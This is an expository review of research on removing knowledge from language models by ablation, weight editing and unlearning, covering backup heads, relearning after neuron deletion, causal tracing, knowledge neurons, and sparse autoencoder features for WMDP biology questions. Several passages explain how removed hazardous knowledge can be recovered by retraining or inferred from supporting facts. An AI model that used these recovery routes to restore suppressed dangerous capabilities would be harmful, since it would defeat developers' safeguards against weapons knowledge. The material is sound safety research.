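The method takes only about two tests per head. It scored 0.94 at identifying the known backup heads, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.60 for ablating heads one at a time. Removing three other heads did similar damage but didn't reveal the backups, so the developer must already know which heads are the main ones. The method is also less convincing on a wider range of tasks, with an average rank correlation of only 0.12 between growth and directly measured repair across 12 tests.

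Removing backup heads along with the main heads need not cause much collateral damage. Ablating GPT-2's name movers and their eight backups changed its predictions on unrelated text less than ablating the name movers and eight random heads did. But copying names is a narrow skill, and the backups for a broader one may have many other uses.

Another way to catch backups is to score the units again after each round of deletions, as Pochinkov and Schoots did to remove a model's coding ability. But their scores are based on activity, and a neuron that suppresses an answer may be very active on the forget set. Deleting it would make that answer more likely. A developer needs to know whether a unit promotes or suppresses an answer, as well as how large its effect is.

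Training can also change the amount of repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on the name task steadily increased the self-repair of one name mover. If this holds more generally, fine-tuning a model on the abilities it should keep might also strengthen backups for any unwanted ability that shares parts with the wanted ones.

Self-repair makes ablation less reliable, but ablation can usually still identify the most important units. In DeepMind's model, later layers restored only part of the lost effect on average. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few units matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate of their importance rarely hides them. For example, if one head contributes 2 logits and later layers restore 70% of that after it is ablated, the remaining drop is 0.6 logits. If a typical head contributes 0.02 logits, that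 drop is still thirty times larger than the typical head's contribution. Moderately important units are easier to misjudge.

Some circuits may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing the circuit that four models use for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, and then searching the rest of each network again with the same method. The search found no strong replacement, although it could have missed one spread over many edges. Deleting enough parts can also exceed a network's ability to compensate, as when Siam and colleagues pruned coding and mathematics models until their accuracy on the target task was zero.

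## Retraining a network after its place-name neurons are deleted

A damaged network can recover far more through retraining than through self-repair. Developers and customers routinely fine-tune models after release, so an ablation that lasts only until the next round of training offers little protection.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested how long such a removal lasts. In three small language models, they zeroed the half of the neurons that responded most to place names, then retrained the models. One model lost almost all of its ability to find names in text, but regained nearly all of it after two passes through the training data.

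### Deleting half the neurons

The models were DistilBERT, with 66 million parameters, DistilGPT2, with 82 million, and a version of GPT-2. Lo and colleagues first fine-tuned each model for three *epochs* (passes through the training data) to tag the names in news stories as people, places, organisations or other names. They then ranked the neurons by

|average activation on place names − average activation on other words|

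A neuron whose activity drops on place names ranks as high as one whose activity rises. The researchers set the weights of the top-ranked half of the neurons to zero and retrained the model on the same task.

The paper's "neurons" are probably dimensions of DistilBERT's residual stream, not neurons in its MLP layers. The paper's numbering fits 768 per layer, which is the stream's width, while each MLP layer has 3,072. If so, the deletion removed about half the dimensions of the stream, which all later layers depend on.

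The table gives F1 scores for all types of name. F1 combines precision P (the share of the model's tags that are correct) and recall R (the share of real names it finds) as 2PR / (P + R), so a perfect score is 1.

| Model and deleted neurons | Before | After deletion | 2 epochs of retraining | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name half | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name half | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
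| DistilGPT2, random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

Deleting the place-name neurons seems to have broken DistilBERT more generally rather than removed one concept. In one run, its score for place names fell from 0.959 to 0.049, and its score for all names, including people and organisations, fell just as low. The model tagged nearly eight times as many names as the text contained, and 98% of its tags were wrong. When Lo and colleagues instead deleted the half of the neurons that responded most to people's names, the overall score was almost the same, at 0.037.

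*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) would class this as *reversible, catastrophic* forgetting, in which other abilities collapse too and retraining restores them. Developers want a permanent loss that leaves everything else intact, which Xu and colleagues found exceptionally hard to achieve.

### Where the place names went

Lo and colleagues tracked the concept during retraining with two measures. *Saliency* is a neuron's position in the ranking, scaled so that the top 100 neurons score 1. *Similarity* compares the five tokens that most activated a neuron before the deletion with the five that most activate it after retraining. It is the cosine between the average word vectors of the two sets. A value of 1 means the same topic, and a value near 0 means unrelated topics.

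Before the deletion, DistilBERT's last layer had 22% of the neurons with a saliency above 0.5, more than any other layer. After retraining, it had 9%, and layer 4 had the most, with 20%. In DistilGPT2, the layer with the most salient neurons changed from layer 6 to layer 5, while in GPT-2 the salient neurons were spread fairly evenly across the layers after retraining. Lo and colleagues conclude that the concept moved to earlier layers.

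However, saliency is a relative measure, which weakens this conclusion. If the deleted neurons stay inactive, they drop to the bottom of the new ranking and the remaining neurons fill the top half. The remaining neurons' average saliency then rises from 0.25 to 0.75, even if they learn nothing about places during retraining. Lo and colleagues adjusted the figures for the number of remaining neurons in each layer, but the most salient neurons in DistilBERT were still in the last layers.

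The words that activate each neuron are better evidence. Before the deletion, one DistilBERT neuron responded most to surnames such as "Wilcox" and "Navarro". After two epochs of retraining, its top words included "Congo", "Delhi" and "Hague". Another neuron had "Bronze" and "Egyptian" among its top five words before the deletion. After eight epochs, its top words still included both, along with "Maltese", "Malaysian" and "Nordic", so it had become polysemantic.

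Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons which already held a related concept are primed to take over the deleted one, but the evidence is mixed. Most neurons in DistilGPT2 kept similar topics whether or not they had taken up place names. In the DistilBERT test with people's names, the last layer had the highest average saliency after retraining (0.87) but the lowest average similarity (0.04). Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link.

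### Random deletions did more harm

Deleting a random half of DistilGPT2's neurons halved its score, while deleting the half that responded most to place names lowered it by only 11%. Lo and colleagues write that the smaller drop confirms that they removed important features. But if the ranking had found the neurons that matter most for tagging names, deleting them should have done more harm than deleting neurons at random. They explain the result by saying that random neurons are unlikely to hold concepts critical to the task, but that would be a reason to expect less harm from deleting random neurons.

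The ranking probably fell short because a neuron can respond to place names without the model using that response to tag them. A random half also includes many neurons that respond equally to all words. These rank low for place names, but the model may need them to process any text. The score covers every type of name, so DistilGPT2 may have lost more of its ability to tag places than the score shows, but the ranking clearly missed much of what the model relies on.

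Lo and colleagues ran the random control only on DistilGPT2, so DistilBERT's collapse may have come from losing half its neurons, regardless of which ones. By contrast, a random control supported the ranking that Kum's group used to remove coding ability.

The recovery is also hard to interpret. The retraining used the task's own data, which contains about 7,000 labelled place names, and lasted two epochs, compared with three when the models first learned the task. DistilBERT may simply have learned to tag names again, helped by what it knew about places from pretraining. DistilGPT2 ended up above its original score even after random deletions, presumably because the first three epochs had been too few.

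A fairer comparison would delete the same neurons from a model that had not yet learned to tag names, then train it for the same two epochs. The results may not carry over to larger models. A developer who wants to keep a model useful also would not delete half its neurons, and a smaller deletion would leave more of the network intact to help it recover.

### What relearning speed can show

In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described the *savings effect*, in which people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. Similarly, if a network regains an ability faster than a comparable model learns it for the first time, the network has probably kept some of the information.

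In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested whether speech recognition models relearn a lost language faster than other models learn it for the first time. They trained models on German and then on French until the models had lost their German. When retrained on German, these models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models trained only on French. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had started with English, so the advantage didn't come only from having learned another language first. It shrank most when the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a French-only model. The advantage is real but small, and detecting it required the controls.

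Even a large recovery from zero doesn't by itself prove that a network once had an ability. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) describes image classifiers that were trained without one of ten classes and scored 0% on it. After a relearning procedure, they scored between 12% and 54% on the missing class, depending on which class it was.

A network that seems to lack a capability before retraining may still relearn it quickly. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same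 outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the advantage must have come from the bilingual model's old weights.

In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) looked for stored knowledge directly, using two-layer networks whose weights show which logical patterns they have learned to detect. Gradient ascent stopped the networks from detecting one pattern but barely changed its encoding, and retraining on all the patterns restored detection in a median of 9 epochs. When they instead trained a second network to imitate the first on everything except that pattern, the encoding was gone. The same retraining never restored detection within 60 epochs, although training on the missing pattern alone restored it in 17.

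Fine-tuning a model to remove knowledge can create neurons that suppress it, as *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes, and retraining then only has to disable those neurons. Ablation only zeroes existing neurons, so it doesn't create suppressing ones. If an ablated model relearns an ability faster than a model that never had it, other neurons probably still hold part of that ability.

Slow relearning is as ambiguous as fast relearning as evidence of how much information a network retains. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained a model with about 1 billion parameters on text from which they had filtered medical documents. At regular intervals, they also trained it to predict some of the removed documents *badly*. This model later needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model does, about 20 times as many as a model trained only on the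 filtered text. It is very unlikely to have contained less medical information than that model, since it had seen more medical text. Training it to predict medical documents badly apparently made medicine harder to learn.

The result of the comparison can also depend on the data. In *UNO* (2025), image generators that had unlearned a class recovered less of it than a retrained control did when the images were handwritten digits, but more when they were celebrity faces.

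### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Another weakness of relearning time is that retraining on the removed material can teach it again. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoid this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by retraining the model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others.

They define removal strictly. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If a method has removed the answer, the resulting weights should be no different, apart from chance, than they would be if the true answer were the other year. In symbols, where θ is the original weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning and Y the answer,

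I(U(θ), Y) = 0

meaning that nobody could learn anything about the answer from the weights. It isn't practical to measure this quantity in a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it in four steps:

1. Collect facts that give no clue to one another.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

If the model can answer the test questions after retraining, the answers must have remained in its weights after the neurons were deleted, because the retraining can't have supplied them.

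Deeb and Roger tried this on Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. The facts included the years of 20th-century events, exam questions from unrelated subjects, and questions about biological weapons and hacking. The three unlearning methods were gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained data, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They tuned each method so that accuracy on other questions fell by at most 5%.

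For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. With RMU, accuracy on the years remained high after retraining even when the unlearning was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other questions to 25%, no better than guessing.

The results differed for the birth years of invented people, which the researchers had to teach the model by fine-tuning. RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but the other two methods kept recovery below 35%. Guessing among four options would give about 25% if the original model knew nearly all the answers, so the test could find little information left after these two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. This may also matter for the place-name experiment, since DistilBERT learned to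 tag names through fine-tuning but learned about places in pretraining.

Because the birth years were invented, a model that had never learned them could also serve as a control. It reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so knowing some of the facts helped little in predicting the others. Retraining did recover the information in an earlier version of the data that listed a few names twice with different years, but correcting those entries reversed the result.

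Deeb and Roger also checked that the test can find knowledge they knew was present. They taught a model the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide the years for some people and keep them for others. Accuracy on the hidden years fell from 98% to 35%. After retraining on some of the hidden years, accuracy on the rest rose to 83%. The test could still miss facts hidden in separate parts of a model, because recovering one would not help recover the others.

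In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) doubt that the facts in such tests are as independent as they look. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before the questions existed, on multiple-choice questions about invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions about other invented authors it had never encountered, apparently because it could infer some of the answers from patterns in the questions. They argue that a test should add as little information to the model as possible.

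Retraining sometimes restores more knowledge than the retraining examples could have taught. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model that had undergone RMU scored 29.9% on questions about biological weapons. After retraining on just five examples from the *retain* set, it scored 62.4%, close to its original 64.4%. Five examples can't teach a model the answers to more than a thousand questions. In Feng and colleagues' own experiments, though, retraining restored accuracy when they scored the model by which answer letter it preferred, but much less so for one unlearning method when they scored it by the text of the answers.

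The form of the retraining text also matters. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that text with the same syntax as the forgotten material restored nearly all of it after about 24 steps. Text that matched the format of the test questions had a much weaker effect.

Deeb and Roger's method doesn't work for skills, because practising some programming problems teaches a model to solve others. For skills, the best comparison is still with a model trained on filtered data, which researchers also use to judge relearning after gradient routing. But how much fine-tuning a filtered model needs to catch up depends on what the test measures. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) withstood up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on questions related to biological threats. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed only 0.1 million tokens to catch up at predicting medical papers, which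 a model can do better just by picking up their style.

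## Deleting facts at the place where a network seems to store them

A developer could look for the parts of a network that store the knowledge and change only those, instead of deleting the neurons that respond most to a concept, as Lo's group did. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on single facts, because a fact has one right answer and is easier to follow through a network than a skill.

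### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which Das's group later used on toxic language, to find where a model recalls a fact. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The method has three steps:

1. Run the model normally and save its internal state at every token and every layer.
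2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle". The model loses track of the subject and usually gets the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer put back the state saved in step 1. Then let the model continue.

The effect of that state is

P("Seattle") in step 3 − P("Seattle") in step 2

Repeating step 3 for every token and layer shows which states can bring the answer back. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced this fact in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the normal run and 0.001 in the noisy one. If restoring one state raised the noisy run's probability to 0.301, that state would have an effect of 0.3.

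Meng and colleagues averaged the effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from MLP layers. They proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve stored information about the subject, and that attention heads in later layers copy it to the end of the sentence.

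They tested this by editing facts with a method called ROME. It treats a matrix W in one MLP layer as a lookup table. The table turns a key k, which represents the Space Needle, into a value Wk, which holds what the model recalls about it. ROME computes a new matrix W′ such that

W′k = v

where v is a value that makes the model answer "Paris", and it changes the results for other keys as little as possible. On a standard test, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after such edits. ROME overwrites facts and doesn't delete any part of the network.

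### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, did try deletion. They looked for the individual MLP neurons behind facts in BERT, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. For each neuron, they raised the activation from 0 to its normal value w in 20 steps and measured how sensitive the probability of "Dublin" was at each step:

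score = w · (average gradient of the probability as the activation rises from 0 to w)

A neuron may score highly because of the wording of one prompt, so the researchers kept only neurons that scored highly on most of the prompts for the same fact. This left about four *knowledge neurons* per fact, out of 36,864. The researchers had adjusted the cutoff until the average was between two and five, so the small number isn't a discovery about the network.

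Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average. Zeroing a similar number of neurons chosen for their high activation lowered it by 1.5%, so the scores clearly identified neurons that affect the answer. But a 29% drop lowers a probability of 0.5 to about 0.36, so the right answer may still be the most likely one.

Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole types of fact by permanently zeroing the output vectors of 20 neurons. For people's places of birth, perplexity rose from 1,450 to 2,996, while perplexity on other facts rose by 1%. But a starting perplexity of 1,450 means that BERT gave the right birthplace an average probability below one in a thousand, so there was little knowledge to remove. BERT knew people's citizenship much better, with a starting perplexity of 28, and the same operation raised it only to 38.

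Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, found that the same search also identifies neurons for grammar. One BERT neuron mattered whenever the right word was "these" or "those" rather than "this" or "that". Zeroing it made plural words less likely but also affected "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but tends to appear with plural nouns. In their reported grammar tests, zeroing such neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect word.

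ROME had a different weakness in that its edits could fail to carry over to other wordings of the same fact. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of wording, and that calling these patterns knowledge is misleading.

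### Where a fact passes and where to change it

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effects. Hase's group tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J got right. For each fact, they applied ROME at nine layers and scored each edit from 0 to 1 by how far it raised the probability of a new, false answer.

At layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

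These percentages make the result look stronger than it is. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% presumably reflects the failures at the last layer.

Still, tracing didn't help in other tests either. Hase and colleagues tried fine-tuning instead of ROME, located facts by zeroing MLP outputs instead of restoring them, and looked separately at 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. In the test closest to removal, they lowered the probability of the right answer instead of raising that of a false one, and the tracing effect explained at most 0.3 percentage points more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

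Hase's group explain this by distinguishing what tracing measures from what an edit has to do. A strong tracing effect means that a state carries enough information to bring the answer back. An edit only has to change the final answer, and the residual stream lets one layer override others. Suppose layers 14 to 18 together add 4 to the logit of "Seattle", and an edit makes layer 6 add 10 to the logit of "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", although layers 14 to 18 may still add their 4 to "Seattle".

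These results don't establish where to edit a network to remove a fact. In the same example, the edit at layer 6 succeeds by Hase's measure but leaves the old fact in place. A developer who wants to remove a fact needs to know where to make a change so that neither rephrasing the question nor a little retraining can recover it.

### Looking a fact up and expressing it

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They argue that methods like causal tracing favour the wrong parts of the network because these methods score each part by its effect on the model's output. The parts with the largest effects tend to be the ones that turn a recalled fact into an answer. Changing them may block one way of expressing the fact while the model still recalls it internally.

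Guo and colleagues therefore searched for the layers that look the fact up. Using 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football, they trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal state at each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They took the MLP layers in these ranges to be where the model looks up the sport.

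A wider set of facts had too many possible answers for the researchers to use probes. For these facts, they first found the attention heads and MLP layers that directly affect the answer, then the earlier MLP layers that supply those components with information.

They then fine-tuned only the chosen parts, keeping the number of trainable parameters equal for most ways of choosing them. In one experiment, they trained the models to forget that the basketball players play basketball. The table shows how often the models still gave the right sport in the original wording and in a multiple-choice question, and their accuracy on other athletes and on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

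| Parts trained | Basketball players, original wording | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Chosen at random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

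Causal tracing worked poorly here. Training only the parts it selected left the fact available in 85% of the multiple-choice questions, far more than training the whole model did. Training the fact-lookup layers gave the best result, but it was only about nine points better than training the whole model.

The 11% is also suspiciously low. The multiple-choice questions offered four sports, so a model with no information about an athlete would pick basketball about a quarter of the time. Since every fact to be removed had the same answer, the models may partly have learned to avoid the word "basketball".

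A second experiment rules out that shortcut. Guo and colleagues chose 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports and trained the models to name a wrong sport for each. Only the edits to the fact-lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they beat the other methods in the main comparison by more than 40%.

The researchers also applied Deeb and Roger's relearning test, retraining the models on half the athletes and testing them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information when causal tracing guided the edit, and about 20% when the edit was in the fact-lookup layers. But training the whole model, all the MLP layers or randomly chosen parts also gave results close to 20%. On the wider set of facts, the models recovered no more than 7% with any method, so the test couldn't distinguish between the methods.

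A probe could still detect the original sport in the early layers almost every time after edits guided by causal tracing. It detected the sport least often after edits to the fact-lookup layers. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the fact-lookup layers, because Guo's group had used the same kind of probe to choose them.

All of these experiments retrained parts of the model. Guo and colleagues also tested ablation itself by training a mask that set some weights to zero and left the rest unchanged. Masks in the parts chosen by their effect on the output needed far fewer zeros to stop the models from naming basketball in response to the original wording. But only masks in the fact-lookup layers also worked on multiple-choice questions. On the wider set of facts, masks in those layers did less damage to facts the model should keep, but the researchers found no significant difference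 on paraphrased prompts.

### Forming an answer and reading it out

Guo's group used one range of layers for all the athletes. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that the right layer differs from one input to the next. They distinguish *formation*, in which the model works out the next token, from *readout*, in which the remaining layers turn the result into output. Since readout is a general skill, they want unlearning to disrupt formation only.

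To separate the two stages, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on questions about 200 invented authors and another copy on the same questions, leaving out those on 5% of the authors. On the answers about the missing authors, the second copy predicted 61% of the tokens correctly, many of them presumably ordinary words that anyone could guess. The researchers then ran the second copy on the same text but replaced its internal state at one layer with the first copy's state. Its accuracy rose to 100%, so a model that had never learned these facts could read them out of the first copy's state.

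Some of this is unsurprising, since the state at the last layer is practically a finished answer. How early the transplant starts to work is more informative. Kim and colleagues define the boundary between formation and readout as the earliest layer where the transplant succeeds and continues to succeed at every later layer. This layer varied widely between inputs.

Outside an experiment, a developer has no second copy that never learned the facts. TULIP therefore estimates the boundary with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final decoding step to the state at an intermediate layer. The estimated boundary is the earliest layer from which the answer stays the top token. If h is the state there and t is the vector the model uses to score the answer token, training minimises

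(cosine of the angle between h and t)²

so that the state no longer points towards the answer. A second term keeps the model's states on other text close to the originals. Only layers up to the boundary receive updates from the first term. TULIP retrains these layers and deletes nothing.

Kim and colleagues compared the resulting model with the copy that had never learned the facts, using a statistical test whose value approaches 1 when the two models' answers look alike. TULIP scored 0.89, compared with 0.54 for the next best method and 0.14 for RMU, which works at a single fixed layer. TULIP's objective did worse when applied at even the best fixed layer than at the boundary for each input. Applying RMU at these boundaries raised its score from 0.09 to 0.39 in a single run.

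TULIP also did well on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. It reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 64.7% to 37.0%, while RMU reduced it to 45.2%. Guessing would give 25%, so some of the hazardous knowledge remained. TULIP also lowered the model's general knowledge score by six points.

The boundary probably doesn't mark where the model retrieves a fact. The logit lens detects an answer only once the state points towards the right output token, and the same information may be present earlier in another form. Guo's probes, for instance, could detect an athlete's sport in the first quarter or so of the network. TULIP removes the alignment with one output direction, but may not remove what led to it. Kim and colleagues found that the forgetting persisted when they rephrased the questions. But when they stored the weights with only four bits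 each, the score fell from 0.89 to 0.30, and they suspect that the change was too narrow to survive the rounding. Retraining is a harsher test than rephrasing or rounding.

### Maps that go out of date

Localisation also describes a network at one moment, and fine-tuning can change which parts perform a task. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on various tasks. During training, they repeatedly extracted the circuit for each task and added up the changes in every edge's causal effect. The circuits changed a good deal, even for tasks the models had already mastered. Attention heads changed much more than MLP layers.

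Methods that locate the important parts, freeze the rest and then train may freeze a part that would have become important during training. Chen and colleagues compared training the whole model, training 800 parts from the circuit and training 800 random parts. On arithmetic, training the circuit's parts worked better than training everything but hardly better than training random parts, so the benefit apparently came from changing fewer parts.

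They ran the same comparison for unlearning, once with the WMDP biology questions and once with *induction*, the skill of continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Answering the biology questions relies more on MLP layers, while induction relies more on attention heads.

| Parts trained | Biology: wrong answers | Biology: other task | Induction: wrong answers | Induction: other task |
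|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 68.5% | 46.7% | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Random parts | 71.6% | 44.1% | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Parts from the circuit | 73.6% | 45.7% | 95.5% | 36.7% |

The circuit beat the random choice by less than one point on induction and by about two on biology, which is still a small gain. Chen and colleagues say that localisation appears to work in unlearning only because researchers usually test it on knowledge, which sits in MLP layers and changes slowly. That may partly explain Guo's results, which also came from facts in MLP layers.

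Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic, extracted the circuit from the fine-tuned model, and then started again, training only the parts in that circuit. This worked clearly better than using the original map, but it isn't yet practical because it requires the full training run that localisation was supposed to improve on.

Their experiments all retrain the chosen parts, but a single deletion with no training afterwards avoids the problem, because the map is current when the developer uses it. The problem returns as soon as somebody fine-tunes the ablated model, because the ability can then form in parts that the map left out.

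### Facts a model can work out again

Even knowing exactly where a fact is stored may not be enough to remove it, because a model can sometimes derive a missing fact from others. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Harry Potter novels. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. Deeb and Roger's relearning test uses unrelated facts, so it doesn't cover this kind of inference.

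Wang and colleagues' method searches for such routes and blocks them. It prompts the model for people connected to Ron, then for people connected to them, until it reaches Ginny. It also decodes the model's intermediate layers to find names that don't appear in its answers, which increased the number of usable routes by 66% in Gemma4-31B and 18% in Qwen3.5-27B. Another language model checks that each route implies the target fact.

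The last step is to choose which supporting facts to remove. Removing all of them would do needless damage, so the method looks for a *minimum cut*, the cheapest set of facts that breaks every route. The cost of a fact is the model's confidence in it. Suppose the model has these confidences:

- Arthur is Ron's father: 0.9
- Arthur is Ginny's father: 0.6
- Molly is Ron's mother: 0.8
- Molly is Ginny's mother: 0.7

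Two routes connect Ron to Ginny, one through each parent. Removing the two facts that identify Ginny's parents breaks both routes with the smallest total penalty, 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, although nobody wanted those facts removed for their own sake.

The researchers applied this to 100 facts from the novels in each model. They removed the chosen facts by fine-tuning, without restricting it to particular layers, so the "cut" is in a graph of facts and the network keeps all its parts. They tried five unlearning methods, and the table shows the results for one that also trains on facts to be kept. The first score for each model runs from 0, when the supporting routes are as strong as before, to 1, when they are all broken. The second is the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer stayed the same.

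| Facts removed | Qwen: routes broken | Qwen: nearby facts | Gemma: routes broken | Gemma: nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |

Breaking more routes damaged more of the surrounding knowledge, and in Gemma the minimum cut left many routes at least partly usable. The method also became less effective with more target facts. In Qwen, the average score across the five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 target facts to 0.73 with 200.

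Wang and colleagues score a route by whether the model still knows the facts along it, which doesn't show that the model would combine them unprompted. This hardly matters to an attacker, who can ask for the supporting facts and draw the conclusion themselves. Dangerous knowledge probably has many more supporting facts than a family relationship does, and many will be ordinary science that a developer wants to keep.

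### What kind of localisation helped

Hase's group concluded that understanding better how a model works may not always show how best to change it, though they think it will probably help sometimes. Niu's group objects that the maps were too crude, and that tracing the whole process from question to answer should give better control. Guo's results partly support this objection. Separating the lookup of a fact from its expression required an account of what the layers do, and doing so led to parts of the network that causal tracing mostly missed.

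The sceptics are right about maps based on a part's effect on the output. In the basketball experiment, using such a map gave much worse results than using no map. Maps that show where information about the subject first appears worked better, but their advantage over training the whole model was smaller than the comparison with causal tracing suggests.

Little of this evidence concerns deletion, because only the experiments with knowledge neurons and Guo's masks tried to remove facts by setting parts of the network to zero. The others rewrote or retrained weights. Zeroing a handful of neurons weakened facts without reliably removing them. Guo's masks worked better. The researchers localised facts in two steps, using interpretability to choose the layers and then gradients to choose the weights within them.

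## Switching off biology features found by sparse autoencoders

Zeroing neurons is a crude way to remove knowledge because so many of them are polysemantic. *Sparse autoencoders*, the additional networks that Antoun's group used to search for a backdoor, rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of *features*, and a researcher can ablate a feature instead of a neuron. If some features represented only dangerous biology, a developer could switch them off and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

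Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried switching off biology features in two small chat models. Setting a feature to zero had no noticeable effect. Pushing features to strongly negative values made the models fail biology questions, but the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

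Let h be the residual stream at one layer and one token. The encoder turns it into a long list of feature activations,

f = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

where σ sets negative values, and in some versions small positive ones, to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the stream as a sum,

ĥ = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

where vᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty on active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each activation with a few entries from a large dictionary. One that Farrell and colleagues used had about 16,000 features for a stream of 2,304 dimensions, with about 59 active on a typical token. Having more features than dimensions allows it, in principle, to separate features that the model stores in superposition. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate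 it most.

To give feature i a new value a, one changes the stream to

h′ = h + (a − fᵢ) · vᵢ

Setting a to 0 ablates the feature. If its activation is 3, ablation subtracts 3vᵢ from the stream, while setting a to −20 subtracts 23vᵢ. A feature's activation never falls below zero in normal use, so setting it to −20 both removes the feature's signal and adds a strong opposite signal, which is a deliberate form of spoofing.

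### The WMDP questions and RMU

The biology questions come from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It contains several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the experts who wrote the questions asked about knowledge that is close to hazardous information or leads up to it. A low score therefore suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score doesn't show that it could help build one.

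Li and colleagues also introduced RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, the fine-tuning method that Xie's group and others used for comparison. It minimises

‖h_new − c·u‖² on hazardous text + α · ‖h_new − h_old‖² on ordinary text

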